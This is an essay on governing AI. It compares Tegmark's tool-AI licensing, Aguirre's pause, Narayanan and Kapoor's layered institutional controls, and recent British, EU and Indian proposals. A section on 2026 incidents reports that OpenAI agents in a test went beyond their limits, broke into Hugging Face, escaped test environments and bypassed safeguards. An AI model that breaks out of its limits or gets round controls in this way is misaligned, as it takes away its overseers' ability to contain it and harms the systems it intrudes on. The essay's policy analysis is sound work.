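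Tegmark proposes that each country approve AI products the way it approves drugs and aircraft. A jet engine must have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour, and the developer of an AGI would have to offer a comparable figure for loss of control. Until a developer could do that, companies could sell tools but not AGI. Tegmark expects the United States and China each to adopt such rules without a treaty, because neither government wants to lose power to a machine. The two countries would then have a shared interest in making others follow.

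Several readers doubted that self-interest would be enough. Their objection is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose a government values its own controlled AGI at 100, a world without AGI at 80, a rival's controlled AGI at 20 and loss of control at 0. Let x be the chance that an AGI escapes control, and suppose that two racing countries are equally likely to win. The government's expected results are:

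| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 80 | 20(1 − x) |
| Government races | 100(1 − x) | 60(1 − x) |

If the rival holds back, the government does better by holding back too whenever x is above 20%. If the rival races, the government does better by racing at any x below 100%. Racing might make both sides careless and so raise x, as Tegmark warns. But that carelessness would have to reduce the chance of keeping control by more than two-thirds before holding back became the better response to a racing rival.

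With these values, Tegmark is right that a government can have a selfish reason to stop. But unless loss of control is nearly certain, that reason holds only if the government believes the other side has stopped too. One reader pointed out that a country could regulate consumer products while secretly building AGI for its military. Aguirre's plan deals with this better than Tegmark's because it includes an international agreement and a way to verify compliance through the chips.

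Another reader expected AGI to become cheap enough to build in small private data centres and eventually on home computers. Governments would then have to inspect ever smaller machines. Aguirre concedes that enforcement will get harder, but argues that a delay would still give people time to learn how to control such systems. A company that breaks the rules is easier to deal with than a rival state, because the law binds its domestic competitors equally and the company would still need advanced chips if it moved abroad.

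### What would count as a tool

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them reach particular goals. A commenter asked about the arguments that tool AI is no safer than other kinds. Tegmark answered that his definition puts the burden of proof on companies, which could not release a system without a numerical guarantee that people can control it. The commenter objected that this has little to do with the usual meaning of "tool", since it would include an autonomous agent as long as somebody could control it, and that Tegmark had only renamed what the field already called safe or aligned AI.

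Tegmark's definition does work as a demanding safety standard. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told the prime minister there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Under Tegmark's definition, a chatbot that only answers questions might therefore fail to qualify as a tool, while a self-driving car with a well-measured accident rate might qualify. A regulator could defend that result, but people who hear a system called a "tool" will probably assume that it cannot act, which the definition does not require.

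Aguirre's category of passive systems is closer to the usual meaning of tool AI, but scaffolding can turn a passive model into an agent without changing the model. In a footnote, Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either approach would make the system less useful to honest users, who often want a plan.

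The speed cap would not prevent the conversion. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second to produce text as fast as a person thinks. A cap of 10^20 would therefore allow at least 10,000 copies to run at once, which is more than enough for an agent.

A more practical approach is to regulate each deployment. A hospital knows whether its system can send prescriptions, and a bank knows whether its system can move money, so an inspector can check those permissions without understanding the model. This approach does not work for open-weight models that people run privately. Aguirre says regulators should assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. By the same reasoning, regulators should assume that someone will add scaffolding to a passive model once anyone can download it.

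Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as human approval. A clerk who approves 500 recommendations an hour has about seven seconds for each and is hardly making decisions, even though the system itself has no power to act.

### Control without a ban

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that people can usefully approve every action an AI takes. They argue that usually either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor. This fits the experiments on automation bias and the economic pressure to remove human checks. But they do not conclude that AI will escape control, because they think people can control it in many other ways.

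Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capability will keep growing, but want institutions to limit how much power AI systems get. An organisation could audit a system before using it, monitor it for unusual behaviour, install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold, and make its actions reversible where possible. It could also follow the principle of "least privilege" from computer security, which gives each system only the access it needs for its task. For example, a company might let a customer-service chatbot explain the refund policy but not issue refunds. The company would then be choosing to limit the chatbot to a tool, without a law against agents.

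Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary regulation to handle races between companies. Mining, meatpacking and aviation all went through periods in which companies neglected safety because other people bore the consequences of accidents, and regulation made the companies bear more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They think safety helped cause the difference.

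The sample is only a handful of companies, and car crashes are unusually easy to notice. Regulators would have more trouble with a harm that is hard to see, such as the gradual loss of a profession's skills. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although the race between countries that Tegmark describes is partly military.

*AI as Normal Technology* warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, according to a summary by the blogger oliviahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Aguirre favors caution because people who wait can still build AGI later, whereas they may never recover from losing control. He grants that waiting would delay cures for some diseases.

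The disagreement is mostly about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They predict, for example, that it will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. If those predictions are wrong, their case for relying on ordinary institutions will be weaker.

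### Intrusions by agents in 2026

Events in 2026 gave some evidence of how well companies control agents. In July, several OpenAI agents went beyond the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Britain's AI minister about the case in a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). In November, another Commons committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

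A system with no means of acting could not have done any of this directly. It might have written the same commands, but a person would have had to run them. At 30 seconds per command, an intrusion of 1,000 commands would take that person more than eight hours, and they could stop at any point. These incidents are the clearest evidence that limiting AI to tools would prevent some harm.

The incidents do not show that tools cause less harm overall. That would require knowing how often people use each kind of system and how much harm follows. An intrusion leaves records that a company can investigate and disclose, while a voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot may never learn why. The incidents also weaken the grounds for Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism, since the agents got past limits set by some of the world's best-funded developers. But they do not refute the case for layered controls,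 because better monitoring or tighter permissions might have stopped the agents.

The law would also have to cover agents that companies have not released. OpenAI's agents were still in a test when they reached Hugging Face, so a ban on selling agents would not have applied. *Guardrails for growth* lists controls on training and companies' internal use of AI among the gaps in British regulation. Aguirre's strict liability would apply to creating a dangerous system as well as operating it.

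Human attackers can use AI too. After a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, the government said the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The government did not say in the statement whether the attackers used agents. If they did, a ban that kept them from getting agents might have slowed them, but they could still have asked a chatbot for help.

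### Harms that would remain

A ban on agents would not prevent harms in which a tool's output leads a person to take a harmful action or fail to take a helpful one. Someone could still publish a useful design without noticing that it also makes a weapon. A chatbot trained on ratings could still flatter its users, and a high estimate of a patient's chance of dying could still lead doctors to withdraw treatment. Radiologists could still overlook cancers that a program failed to mark.

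Aguirre lists several of these risks in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay. Tools can give dangerous knowledge to people who could not have hired experts, impersonate people in scams, replace workers, and tailor persuasion to individuals. He thinks governments can probably manage tools as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, but only with further laws. These would include strict limits on which models companies may release publicly, rules against impersonation, and a legal duty for assistants to put the user's interests first.

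A law limiting AI to tools also wouldn't ensure that people make the important decisions. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most decisions from a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook. A tool would be enough for this to happen, just as it is when an official signs whatever a model recommends.

### What governments have proposed

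In late 2026, the British government proposed a general principle of human control without limiting which AI systems may act. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that Britain hopes to reach while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Its central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails":

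- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get it.

None of these guardrails distinguishes tools from agents. An agent that people can monitor and stop could satisfy the first, while a chatbot that misleads users in ways they cannot detect would violate it. In this respect the Compact is closer to Tegmark's idea of controllable AI than to Karnofsky's idea of a program that never acts.

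The Compact is still a proposal. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it does not aim to impose requirements on developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute also has no legal power to make companies share their models for testing.

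*Guardrails for growth* contrasts the most advanced AI with "conventional tools" on the grounds that advanced AI can serve many purposes. Aguirre calls this generality, and it applies to a chatbot as much as to an agent. The committee also identifies two gaps, the lack of a power to stop dangerous systems and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. Both matter for tools too, especially open-weight ones.

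Other governments disagree about whether to have international rules. At the G20 summit of November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI and said that responsibility for decisions must always remain with people. The United States had already rejected centralised international control of AI, according to Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI*. Modi's principle would also permit agents, because a person can be legally responsible for a decision a machine made.

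Some narrower rules do depend on what the human does. Utah's acne pilot requires prior approval of the AI's prescriptions only for a set number of initial patients. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to make human oversight possible and to take account of automation bias, but these duties do not yet apply because the EU has postponed them. Aguirre criticises the Act for exempting military AI and for failing to prohibit the development of AGI.

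The EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, comes closest to separating tools from agents. With some exceptions, it forbids organisations to let software alone make decisions that seriously affect a person. A bank may therefore use a program to assess a loan application, but a person normally has to decide. In 2023, the EU's highest court considered a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated people's credit scores and left the lending decisions to banks. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.
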